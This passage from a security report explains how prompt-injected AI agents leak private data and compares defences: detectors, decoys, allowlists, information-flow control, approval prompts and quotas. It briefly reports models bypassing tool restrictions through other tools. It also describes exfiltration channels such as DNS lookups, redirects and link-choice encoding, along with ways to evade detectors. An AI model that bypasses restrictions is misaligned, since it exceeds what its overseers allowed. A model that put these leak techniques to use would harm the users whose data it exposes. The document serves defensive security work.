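A cruder rule ignores the text and checks only the order of events. The operator marks which tools read private data and which can send data out, and the gateway flags an outward call that follows a private read. The rule works whatever form the data takes. It matches the behavior of Zhang and Pei's backdoored models, which read stored memory and then made what looked like a routine search.

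A rule that flags any outward call made after the agent reads private data also flags much of what people want an office assistant to do. trackr.live's *Indirect prompt injection in tool-calling agents* gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's e-mail, looks up the account and drafts a reply, which has the same structure as a theft. The post recommends permitting certain call sequences for certain roles. The rule is even less useful in long sessions, because after one private read it flags every later outward call.

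Data can also leave a little at a time, as in the ZombieAgent attack, which leaked data through its choice of addresses. To detect this, the gateway counts the calls to each host, per session and over longer periods. An agent that reads an online manual page by page also produces a high count. So do retries of failed calls, although the gateway can remove most of these by merging identical calls that arrive within a few seconds.

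### Calls the user did not ask for

None of these signals reflects what the user wanted. Checking a call against the user's request usually requires a second model, because a request such as "prepare notes for the supplier meeting" doesn't list the calls it permits.

*AgentVisor* (2026) checks whether the tool suits the assistant, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user named. The check on arguments catches an attack that uses the expected mail tool but changes the recipient. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares each call with the calls from a separate "shadow" run and blocks, for example, a request for a page outside the site the user asked for.

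Vague requests are the main difficulty here. A user who asks for meeting notes has not mentioned the supplier's website but would probably expect the assistant to look at it. A strict judge would block that visit, while a lenient one would also allow the search for the company's highest price, since the user might want that in the notes too.

### Decoy records

A decoy record, or honeytoken, is false data that no legitimate task needs, such as a fictional customer or a password that opens nothing. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner formalised the idea and distinguished fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later applied it to password files, so that an intruder who tries a false password from a stolen file alerts the server.

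The gateway keeps a list of the decoy values and searches the arguments of every outgoing tool call for them. A match is strong evidence of theft, because nobody should be sending that data anywhere. Reading a decoy is much weaker evidence, since a broad mailbox search may return one by accident, so the alarm should trigger on the outgoing call. Exports and backups that copy a whole set of records will still cause false alarms.

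Decoys can also interfere with legitimate tasks. For example, a false price planted among the supplier's e-mails might end up in the user's notes. Decoys therefore belong in places that ordinary tasks rarely touch, such as a file of credentials. There they catch a thief who takes data in bulk or looks for passwords, but they would not catch one who wants a single price.

Some organisations use decoy documents that contact their owner when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails when a service strips out a file's active parts, as typically happens when a language model takes in a document. Matching the decoy's text avoids that problem, but rewording can defeat it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) combines decoy credentials with a running estimate of how much an agent has leaked over several turns.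 It excludes credentials passed in structured tool-call arguments, so it provides no evidence about the channel most relevant to this report.

### The supplier theft, call by call

During the theft, the assistant searched for the supplier's name, searched for the price, and sent a request to the stranger's server. In a normal session, it would search for the supplier's name and then open the supplier's website.

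| Signal | Theft | Honest session |
|---|---|---|
| New destination | Fires at fetch_page | Fires if nobody has opened the supplier's site before |
| Long or random-looking argument | Does not fire, because the price is short | Does not fire |
| Overlap with private text | Fires at fetch_page, on the price | Fires if the web address came from an e-mail |
| Private read, then outward call | Fires at fetch_page | Fires at fetch_page |
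| Call the request does not imply | Fires at fetch_page, and possibly at the search for the price | Usually does not fire |
| Many small calls to one host | Does not fire, because there is one outward call | Does not fire |
| Decoy in an outgoing argument | Does not fire, unless the price was a decoy | Does not fire |

Four signals fire on the call that sends the price, and at most one earlier search looks doubtful. The search that brought in the planted text was what the user had asked for. The gateway can therefore prevent this theft only if it checks the fetch_page call before the host runs it. A detector that reads finished sessions would raise its alert only after the price had reached the stranger's log.

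Three of those four signals can also appear in the honest session. Two differences help identify the theft. The overlapping text is a confidential price, whereas in the honest session it is a public web address. The user's request also explains a visit to the supplier's site but not to the stranger's.

### Published detectors

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier in Anthropic's coding agent that checks risky tool calls against the user's request and approves or blocks them in place of the user. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because planted instructions arrive through them, and removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent cannot use them to justify its actions.

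The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it flags. The second step cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, but raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial theft attempts. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions while trying to help.

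Miss rates can be far higher on other tasks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on server-administration tasks in which auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The figure doesn't carry over to data theft, because the correct decisions in that test depended on how much the user had authorised, and another model did much of the labelling. It is still a reason to distrust a miss rate from a single test set.

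Meta's AlignmentCheck also judges an agent's actions against the user's request. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) released it in *LlamaFirewall* as an experimental tool that can halt an agent before it sends an outgoing request. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested the released prompt on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle mail, travel, banking and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results.

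Other detectors learn what normal or attacked sessions look like. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for abnormal sequences in traces that a gateway can collect without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. Zavrak trained classifiers on the text of arguments and results in whole sessions. The strongest classifier, which combined many decision trees, did well on the RAS-Eval benchmark but much worse on ATBench.

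| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | 1,000 artificial thefts; 10,000 real calls | 94.3% | 0.4% of calls | No figure published |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, tested by Abbasi and colleagues | 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions | 90.0% | 17.3% of sessions | None in this test, which used finished sessions |
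| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, same testers | Same sessions | 88.3% | 3.8% of sessions | Same |
| Zavrak's best classifier on RAS-Eval | Tasks absent from training | 92.7% | 7.1% of sessions | None; runs after the session |
| Zavrak's best classifier on ATBench | Mostly sessions of two or three calls | 61.3% | 21.1% of sessions | None; runs after the session |

The false-alarm rates depend heavily on the test data. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo, but 31.3% in AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions that includes harmless ones made to resemble attacks.

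Zavrak found that detection depends on reading the text in the trace. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One type of classifier reached 0.917 with the text but only 0.640 with tool names, lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. An operator who keeps message content out of the trace for privacy therefore loses much of this ability to detect attacks. Even with the text, the classifier caught only 36.8% of 57 attacks that changed only the arguments. Data theft through an otherwise normal call may look much like these attacks.

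A detector can also score well on one benchmark and fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, and none did better than guessing on AgentDojo. One had scored an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, partly because of unintended patterns in the generated data. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. New tools also caused errors. When the researchers hid all the tool names from a detector that reads sequences of calls, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, still worked on both, probably because it checks whether an action serves the user's request.

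Checks that run before a call have to be quick. PromptGuard 2, the part of LlamaFirewall that scans incoming text for known forms of attack, takes 19.3 or 92.4 milliseconds per 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, depending on the model's size. A large model that reasons about each call normally takes longer. Anthropic limits the delay by allowing file reads and edits within the project without running its classifier.

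### Why most alerts are false

If an operator's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alerts a day. If 10 of the calls are malicious and the detector catches them all, only about 1% of its alerts will be real.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real, called precision, is:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

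Here π is the share of calls that are malicious, TPR is the share of malicious calls the detector flags, and FPR is the share of harmless calls it flags. When π is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on FPR. For half the alerts in this example to be real, the detector could flag no more than one harmless call in 100,000. At the 0.4% FPR that Anthropic measured, it would flag 4,000 harmless calls a day.

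Anthropic can tolerate that rate because each refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The same detector would be useless if a person had to review every alert.

Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and Abbasi and colleagues found it in detectors for agents. Even when they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacked, far more than in the example above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. TraceAegis had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, above 0.94, but about half of its test sessions were abnormal, so the score is a poor guide to its precision in real use.

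False alerts also tire the people who review them. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, testers reviewing permission prompts caught 13.6% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, against 89% for the classifier. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were not specifically thefts. Still, the result weakens the case for Costello's proposal that a person approve an agent's sensitive actions, unless the prompts are rare.

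### Joining signals over a session

One remedy is to require more than one signal before raising an alert. Suppose the million calls form 100,000 sessions of 10 calls, with each theft in a different session. A signal that wrongly flags 0.1% of calls will then flag about 1% of harmless sessions, so counting by session alone barely reduces false alerts. Requiring two signals in the same session reduces them greatly, provided the signals have different innocent causes. The table assumes that each signal catches 90% of thefts and that the two signals' misses are independent.

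| Alert rule | False alerts a day | Thefts caught, of 10 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | About 1,000 | 9 | Under 1% |
| Two signals with unrelated causes | About 10 | 8 | About 45% |
| Two signals, where the second also fires in a fifth of the harmless sessions that set off the first | About 200 | 8 | About 4% |

The supplier example suggests that the bottom row is more realistic. In the honest session, one visit to a new supplier's website could set off three signals. An operator would do better to pair a new destination with a call that the request doesn't explain than with an earlier private read. Requiring two signals also misses thefts that set off only one, so a decoy in an outgoing argument should raise an alert by itself.

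The gateway can also combine signals across users. If several employees' assistants contact the same unfamiliar host on one day, each call may look minor, but together they suggest that someone has sent those employees the same planted e-mail. Repeated blocked calls are another useful sign. Claude Code, for example, stops and asks the user after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session.

After an alert, investigators need to find how the attacker's instructions got in. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a suspicious call, comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. In a test that mixed successful attacks with logs of 1,800 harmless requests and 9,000 harmless calls, it identified the call that had brought in the instructions 94.17% of the time. The method requires records of the agent's reasoning, and someone must already have noticed the suspicious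 call. In the supplier case, it could trace the fetch_page call back to the stranger's e-mail, which the operator could then look for in other mailboxes.

### The limits of inspecting content

Better detectors will not remove the need for other defences. An attacker can put the same information in any number of forms, and a detector has to recognise the one used. In ZombieAgent, the outgoing addresses contained no private data. Some thefts also bypass the inspected record, as when a browser loads an image or a program in the sandbox looks up a domain name.

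Attackers also control some of the data that many detectors use. Abbasi and colleagues found that several of their detectors relied on the length of tool results. Changing that length in the attacked sessions cut the share of attacks one detector caught from 77.1% to 3.3%, although they did not check whether the altered attacks would still fool an agent.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a detector misses 5.7% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will get through about 69% of the time. A rule that refuses to send private data to an unapproved host does not have to recognise the data. It would have blocked the price in any form, but also some legitimate visits to a new supplier's website.

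## Rules on where data may be sent

A rule that refuses calls to unapproved hosts works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, because it checks only where a call is going. It fails if the approved list includes a host where an attacker can collect data, or if some traffic never reaches the gateway that enforces it.

### Approved hosts

Each tool can have its own list. In the office assistant, search_mail needs only the company's mail server and search_documents only its file store, so those lists are short and rarely change. fetch_page is harder to restrict because it is meant to visit sites that nobody listed in advance. The operator could approve the websites of current suppliers and add others on request, but then the assistant couldn't research a new supplier until someone approved its site.

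Before approving a host, the operator should check whether an outsider could read anything the assistant sends there. Outsiders can if the host lets them create accounts, forms or pages, if it forwards visitors to other sites, or if it opens addresses on a visitor's behalf, as Bing did for Copilot. Many well-known hosts fail this test. Willison thinks developers could safely build on a page-fetching tool limited to hosts that cannot leak data, but he calls finding such hosts "a tricky proposition".

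Data can also leak through the AI provider's own service. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reports that researchers at the security company Oasis found that Claude's code sandbox could not contact outside servers but could reach Anthropic's API. An attacker who planted their own Anthropic key could have collected the victim's past conversations through the same gap that PromptArmor found in Claude Cowork. An operator can close this gap and keep using the API by keeping keys out of the sandbox. The gateway then attaches the company's own key to each approved request and discards any other key.

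In the developer version of Anthropic's page-fetching tool, approving a domain also approves its subdomains, according to the tool's documentation, *Web fetch tool* (as of June 2026). This is risky where a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain. The list of approved domains can also include a single section of a site, which suits hosts that many people share. The documentation warns that letters from other alphabets can make a hostile domain look identical to an approved one, and recommends using only plain ASCII names.

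The gateway should follow redirects itself and check each new host against the list of approved hosts. If it checked only the first address, a single approved host that redirects to any address could be used to send data to every other host. Oasis found that claude.com would forward visitors this way without validating the address.

### Isolating the network

A list of allowed hosts has no effect on traffic that bypasses the gateway. Agentforce and ChatGPT's code environment both leaked data through domain-name lookups while their web restrictions were in place. Running the agent's code on a network that connects only to the gateway, without its own DNS service, prevents this. To request a page, a program sends the host's name to the gateway, which checks the name against the list and looks it up only if it is listed. If the gateway looked up the name first, the attacker's DNS server would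 receive it, along with any data it contained, even if the gateway then refused the connection.

Connections to internal services also need limits. The leak between ChatGPT accounts required write access to the shared package store. Read-only credentials would have prevented it while still allowing package downloads.

Network rules also apply when a model gets around a restriction in one tool by using another. Google's Antigravity refused to open files that a developer had excluded, but Willison quotes a log in which the model inferred that the restriction would not apply to its command-line tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude also got around limits in its fetch tool during testing and internal use.

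### Rules about addresses

An operator who cannot list hosts in advance can limit which addresses the agent opens. Anthropic did this with its page-fetching tool, web_fetch. Code outside the model checks each address and lets Claude open only those that have already appeared in the conversation, so Claude cannot leak data, such as a price, by writing it into an address it composes.

The rule blocked the obvious attack. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes asking Claude to put his name into an address on his own server, and the request failed. An attack using links on a page the tool had already fetched succeeded because the rule also allowed those links. The rule's designers in effect assumed that an unaltered address carries no private information, but the choice of which link to open can reveal some.

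A choice among n addresses reveals at most log₂ n bits, so one choice among 1,000 can reveal about 10 bits, enough for a three-digit price. Anthropic's developer tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data a composed address could carry but not how much a choice among addresses reveals. A cap on the number of fetches would limit the total leaked through choices, but the tool's documentation gives no default cap.

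Willison (2026) writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that he had been impressed by the design before Paul found the gap. Anthropic fixed it by stopping web_fetch from following links, which makes the tool somewhat less convenient. Claude can no longer go from a supplier's home page to its product list unless the user or the search tool supplies the list's address.

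According to the June documentation, the rule in the developer version also accepted addresses from the results of the developer's own tools. In the office assistant, search_mail would be such a tool, so every address in the stranger's e-mail would qualify. The rule would stop the supplier theft as it happened, because the model composed that address, but not a version in which the e-mail listed addresses for the model to choose from. Willison noticed in September 2025 that the user's message is not always safe either, since many applications paste outside text into it. An operator should therefore record who supplied each address and open only those that the user typed or a trusted search returned.

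Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that some risk remains, and suggests that developers worried about data theft turn off the fetch tool, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to approved domains.

*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards for the web addresses that ChatGPT opens, which use a different test. According to *How OpenAI prevents URL-based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents*, the system opens an address automatically if that exact address is already known to exist publicly, independently of the user's conversation. It does not have to judge whether the site is reputable. An address containing the user's price would almost certainly not be public already.

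This test should also exclude pages created for a single victim. It does not exclude public pages that an attacker published beforehand, so the agent's choice among them could still leak some information. It would also delay harmless requests to private links, such as one to a document that a supplier has shared with one customer.

### Keeping private data, untrusted content and outward channels apart

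Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of his three conditions, and that the ability to send data outward is usually the easiest to remove. An office assistant may need all three in a day, but rarely at once. The operator can therefore apply the rule to each session, so that no single session may do all of the following: read private data, read untrusted content and send data outward.

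Mail is private and also untrusted, so a session that can call search_mail already meets two of the conditions and must not have fetch_page. The assistant could prepare the meeting notes in two sessions:

- A web session has only fetch_page and starts from what the user typed. It summarises the supplier's website.
- A notes session has search_mail and search_documents. It receives the summary and writes the notes, and the interface displays them without loading images from outside servers.

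A hostile website could still put false statements into the notes, but the notes session has no way to send the price out. The notes session's output must not go back to the web session, because it could contain the price. If several agents can call one another, as in the ServiceNow test, the operator has to assess their combined capabilities.

The host can also enforce the rule within one session by withdrawing fetch_page as soon as search_mail runs. The assistant would then have to visit the supplier's website before reading the mail. This adds almost no overhead, but it fails when the assistant needs a web page because of something it read in the mail.

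Some tools combine all three powers. A browser agent signed in to the user's accounts reads private pages, reads strangers' pages and sends requests. Willison describes a test by the security team at Brave, a browser maker, in which an agentic browser called Fellou visited a hostile page and then passed on the title of a recent message in the user's Gmail. The three powers are also hard to separate in coding agents, which need credentials, documentation from the web and a network connection. Willison recommends limiting what a thief could gain from coding agents by giving them only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

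*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted content it has read cannot trigger a harmful action, each with different trade-offs.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads their results | The assistant could start a mail search but could not write notes from what it found |
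| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside content | Planted text cannot add a call, but it can affect the contents of a planned one |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Suits sorting and filtering, but not tasks that connect several documents |
| Dual model | A model with tools never sees outside content; a model without tools reads it and hands back placeholders | The model with tools cannot adapt its plan to text it has not seen |
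| Code then execute | The model writes a program that makes the calls and sends outside content to a model without tools | Tasks whose next step depends on what a message says are hard to write in advance |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Guards against planted text in the request, not in retrieved content |

In the meeting notes example, fixing the plan in advance would provide most of the protection. The plan would contain one mail search and one visit to the supplier's website, so the stranger's e-mail could not add a search for the price. The operator would still have to make sure the website's address did not come from the mail results, or the stranger could supply it.

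Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with case studies and arguments from how the patterns are constructed, rather than with measured attack rates. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, and recommend designing agents for particular applications. That is probably right for an assistant with a few known tasks, but it gives little help to a company that bought an agent to handle a wide range of tasks.

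### Tracking data from source to outgoing call

Separating powers treats all private data alike. Data-flow tracking is more precise because the host labels each piece of data with its origin and uses that label to decide who may receive the data.

The host first labels data at its source. The label on an item x contains the set R(x) of permitted recipients and a mark showing whether the source is trusted. Much of this information already exists in the sender and recipient fields of an e-mail or the access list of a document.

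The host then carries the labels through each step. If the agent makes something new, z, from x and y, only people allowed to receive both may receive the result:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

When an agent combines data from two sources, the result counts as trusted only if both sources are trusted. A summary of two confidential threads is at least as restricted as either thread.

Finally, the host checks the outgoing call and allows it only if the destination is in R for every argument. During the supplier theft, the labels would change as follows.

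| Data | Permitted recipients | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's name, typed by the user | Anyone, under the operator's policy | Yes |
| The real correspondence with the supplier | The user and the supplier | No |
| The stranger's e-mail | The user and the stranger | No |
| The internal thread with the price | The user and two colleagues | Yes |
| The address made from the stranger's e-mail and the price | The user only | No |

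The host refuses the fetch_page call because the stranger's server is not among the permitted recipients of the address. The label stays the same even if the text is translated or rewritten, so the host does not need to find the price in it.

The model reads the whole conversation at once, and the host cannot see which parts influenced the address. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Every output after the mail search may then go only to the user, so the host also refuses a legitimate visit to the supplier's website. Security researchers call this label creep. An operator can reduce it by having the agent fetch web pages before reading mail, or by keeping private and untrusted text out of the main model's conversation so that the host can track each piece separately.

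### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 brought this approach to tool-calling agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from e-mails and web pages when the program needs it. An interpreter runs the program, keeps a label on every value and checks the operator's policies before each call.

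For the meeting notes, the program would search the mail for the supplier, fetch the supplier's page and pass both to the second model for a summary. The stranger's e-mail would reach only that model, so it could not add a search for the price. It could still distort the summary, which CaMeL does not try to prevent. The interpreter also has a strict mode, which labels values according to the conditions that led to them. This matters when private data determines which address a program opens.

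CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without defences, and used almost three times as many tokens in the median case. The guarantees cover only the policies that someone has written. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that these policies take work to maintain and that requests for approval may tire users.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, a system that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last. The host stores restricted results in variables and shows the model only their names. If the model needs information from a hidden result, an isolated model can answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for planted instructions. The host checks labels before consequential calls. Costa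 and colleagues found that hiding results this way let an agent complete a wider range of AgentDojo tasks securely.

### FlowSeal

CaMeL and FIDES were designed mainly to stop planted instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied an outsider who deals with the agent openly and gets it to disclose private data in what looks like ordinary shared work. They found that defences based on the model's own judgement did badly. One defence required the model to check identity and obtain consent before answering any request for information. The model still leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items when the outsider presented the request as work on a shared page, because it did not treat this as a request for information.

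The FlowSeal defence uses code between the agent and its tools to check where data may be sent. The operator registers sensitive records with their owners and permitted recipients. When a tool returns data, FlowSeal looks for registered records in it and marks them as seen by the agent. Before any call that writes or shares data, it identifies the recipient. It allows calls to trusted recipients and rejects calls to blocked ones. For an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the records the agent has seen and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". That model is not given the conversation, so an outsider has less opportunity to manipulate it.

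Shim and colleagues prove that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". This guarantee is weaker than that of a system that uses only fixed rules. They also tested FlowSeal without that model's judgement. When FlowSeal blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, because the test treated all recipients as unknown and the data owners ignored requests for permission. When FlowSeal allowed every unknown recipient, 24.9% of sensitive items leaked. In this test, a usable system therefore depended on a model's judgement at the last step.

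In simulations based on 105 scenarios, each run three times, the shared-page attack leaked 0.5% of items under FlowSeal, and the other two new attacks leaked 2.3% and 2.2%. Another test used real Gmail and Notion accounts connected through MCP. In that test, the outsider tries to learn which private facts are true from the agent's edits to a shared page. The attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items under PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model gives advice that the agent can ignore, and none under FlowSeal.

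The live result deserves caution because the test was small, covered one attack, and counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word in the page. Shim and colleagues themselves name paraphrase as the main weakness of FlowSeal's checker, so the test would have missed the kind of leak most likely to get through. The comparison also favours FlowSeal because PrivacyChecker could not stop a call.

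FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks that did not require sharing private data, compared with 75.9% for the best rival defence and 81.2% when the researchers switched off FlowSeal's check on outgoing calls. When sharing was the right outcome and the data's owner would consent, FlowSeal delivered the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four rivals, because its agent requested consent less often. That shortfall could be acceptable in an assistant that mostly answers general questions, but not in one whose job is to pass documents between people.

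The effect on running time and cost was smaller. In the simulations, a run took 37% longer than with no defence and cost $0.109 instead of $0.092. Much of the difference came from agents rewording blocked messages and trying again.

FlowSeal assumes that the tools are honest and leaves prompt injection to other defences. The supplier theft begins with prompt injection, so these results do not show that FlowSeal would stop it. FlowSeal also checks only calls that write or share, so it would not check a price sent through fetch_page unless the operator had marked that tool as an outgoing channel. Shim and colleagues also mention that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, which is a reason to limit volume as well.

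Shim and colleagues' criticism of FIDES is less convincing. They write that it leaves enforcement to the model and that their attacks would therefore succeed against it, but they did not test it, and Costa and colleagues describe checks that run in code outside the model.

### Asking a person

Each of these rules sometimes blocks a transfer that the user wants. The usual solution is to ask someone whether to allow it, with enough information for them to make a sensible decision.

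In the supplier theft, a useful confirmation question would show the user the price, the internal thread it came from, the unfamiliar server that would receive it, and the fact that the server's address came from an outsider's e-mail. "Allow fetch_page?" would not help, because the user expects the assistant to open web pages. The host has to build the question from the actual arguments and labels, because a manipulated model might describe the call as a routine lookup and the user could not tell. If the data is unreadable to a person, the host can still name the private messages it came from.

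OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a ChatGPT safeguard that detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in Deep Research. Showing the data would not help if the agent leaked information through its choice of which address to visit, because the user would see an ordinary address with nothing private in it.

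The number of permission questions users see matters as much as their content. *How OpenAI prevents URL-based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents* reports OpenAI's argument that frequent false warnings train people to click through them. Although this is an argument rather than a measurement, it is consistent with Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which reviewers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A question that displays a confidential price might hold attention better, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

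Labels on data can reduce how often the host asks the user for approval. In the notes task, the host would let the assistant search mail and open a supplier's website whose address the user had typed, without asking. It would ask only when labelled data was about to go to a recipient not permitted for that data. The host should refuse some transfers without asking, such as sending a password to an unknown server, because a tired user might approve them.

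Anyone asked to approve a release of data must also have the authority to do so. FlowSeal sends its approval requests to the owner of the data, who may not be the person using the agent. If the confidential price belongs to the purchasing department, an employee preparing for a meeting may not be entitled to approve its release, however clearly the host presents the question.

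## Quotas on outbound data

A quota caps how much data an agent may send, regardless of recipient. This limits the loss when an approved host receives data it should not have or a person approves the wrong transfer. The gateway keeps the count, so text that misleads the model cannot raise the limit.

### What the gateway can ration

The gateway can count five things. The limits below are examples for the office assistant, not recommended values. Free characters are those the model chose itself, so an address copied whole from a trusted source has none.

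| Quantity | Example limit per session | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Outward calls | 20 fetches | A few calls with long arguments |
| Bytes sent | 4,000 bytes | Short secrets |
| Free characters per argument | 256 | Many short calls |
| New destinations | 2 hosts that no agent has contacted before | A thief who needs only one host |
| Private records read before a send | 50 messages | A secret in the first message |

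The supplier theft would stay within all of these limits, because it needed only one fetch, one new host, a few characters and two mail searches. The limits would hinder a thief who tried to take the whole mailbox.

The limit on reading works because an agent cannot leak what it has not read. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent runtime from Amazon, uses this fact to bound the size of a leak. It proposes that the runtime keep two running totals for each kind of private data: the bytes the agent has read, and the bytes it has sent since it began holding that data. The leak cannot exceed the smaller total. If an agent reads 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests, it has leaked at most 64 bytes. The current version of the runtime does not include this design.

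Telling the model to read less is a weak substitute for a limit in code. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured how often agents acquired private data outside the scope of their task, then added an instruction against it to the system prompt. Across 1,182 cases, the rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For all five models tested, the rate stayed above half its original value. *PrivacyPeek* recommends tools that return only the necessary fields. The office assistant's search_mail tool could return the matching passage instead of the whole thread.

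### Fixed allowances and token buckets

The simplest quota gives every session a fixed allowance, such as 20 fetches. The alternative is a token bucket, which refills over time. The bucket holds at most b units, each call spends some, and the gateway adds r units an hour until the bucket is full again. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model processes.) Over a period of t hours, an agent can spend at most

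b + r·t

With b = 10 fetches and r = 5 an hour, that comes to 15 fetches in the first hour, 50 in an eight-hour day and 130 in 24 hours.

A fixed allowance caps the total data a session can send, but a long legitimate task may use it up, and the next session starts with a fresh allowance. A token bucket, which refills over time, suits an assistant that works all day and slows down bursts of calls, but the total it permits keeps growing. An operator can combine a fixed cap on each session with a per-user bucket that carries over between sessions.

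*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination its own bucket and counts bits instead of calls. When a bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination. An attacker who controls D hosts can still receive D × (b + r·t) bits in time t, where b is the capacity of each bucket and r is its refill rate. The operator therefore also needs to limit new destinations or the total sent to all destinations.

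### The most a session can leak

The following worst-case figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the agent obeys the attacker perfectly and uses every character it is allowed.

If a session may make N calls with k free characters each, and each character can take A values, the session can send at most

N × k × log₂ A bits

A character chosen from a set of 64 carries 6 bits, so twenty fetches with 256 free characters each carry 20 × 256 × 6 = 30,720 bits, or 3,840 bytes. If the tool accepts arbitrary bytes, as a file upload does, the gateway should count 8 bits for each one, which raises the total to 5,120 bytes.

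That is far too little to send a mailbox, but the session could send more than 230 random 20-character passwords. Each password contains about 131 bits if its characters are drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters.

The gateway should count an argument's length against the quota instead of its measured entropy, at least for short arguments, because the entropy formula used in detection can underestimate how much they reveal. The formula gives the string "847" 1.58 bits per character, or less than 5 bits in total, but a thief who did not know a three-digit price learns about 10 bits from it.

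### Choosing an address also leaks data

Even with a quota of zero free characters, an agent can leak data through its choice of which approved page to open. Each choice among 1,000 pages can reveal about 10 bits, so 13 calls are enough to leak a 128-bit key. This works only if the attacker can see which pages the agent opens, for instance by owning them, so a list of 1,000 pages on trustworthy sites is much safer than these figures suggest.

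Paul's attack on Claude used choices of this kind. According to Willison, the site had Claude follow its links letter by letter to spell out the user's name. Each choice among 26 letters reveals at most 4.7 bits. A cap of five fetches would have limited the attacker to four letters, since the first fetch only opened the site, but four letters are enough for some names. The optional cap on Anthropic's fetch tool applies to a single request to the model, so an operator whose sessions span several requests has to count fetches across them separately.

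Google's *Select URL overview* describes a Chrome feature that let a website use data about the user from other sites to choose which of several addresses to display, subject to a quota. Choosing among eight addresses used 3 bits. Each site could use 6 bits per page load and 12 bits a day, but a choice counted toward the daily limit only when the displayed content took the user to a new page. All the sites on a page shared a further limit of 12 bits. Once a site had used up its quota, the browser displayed the first address on the list regardless of the data.

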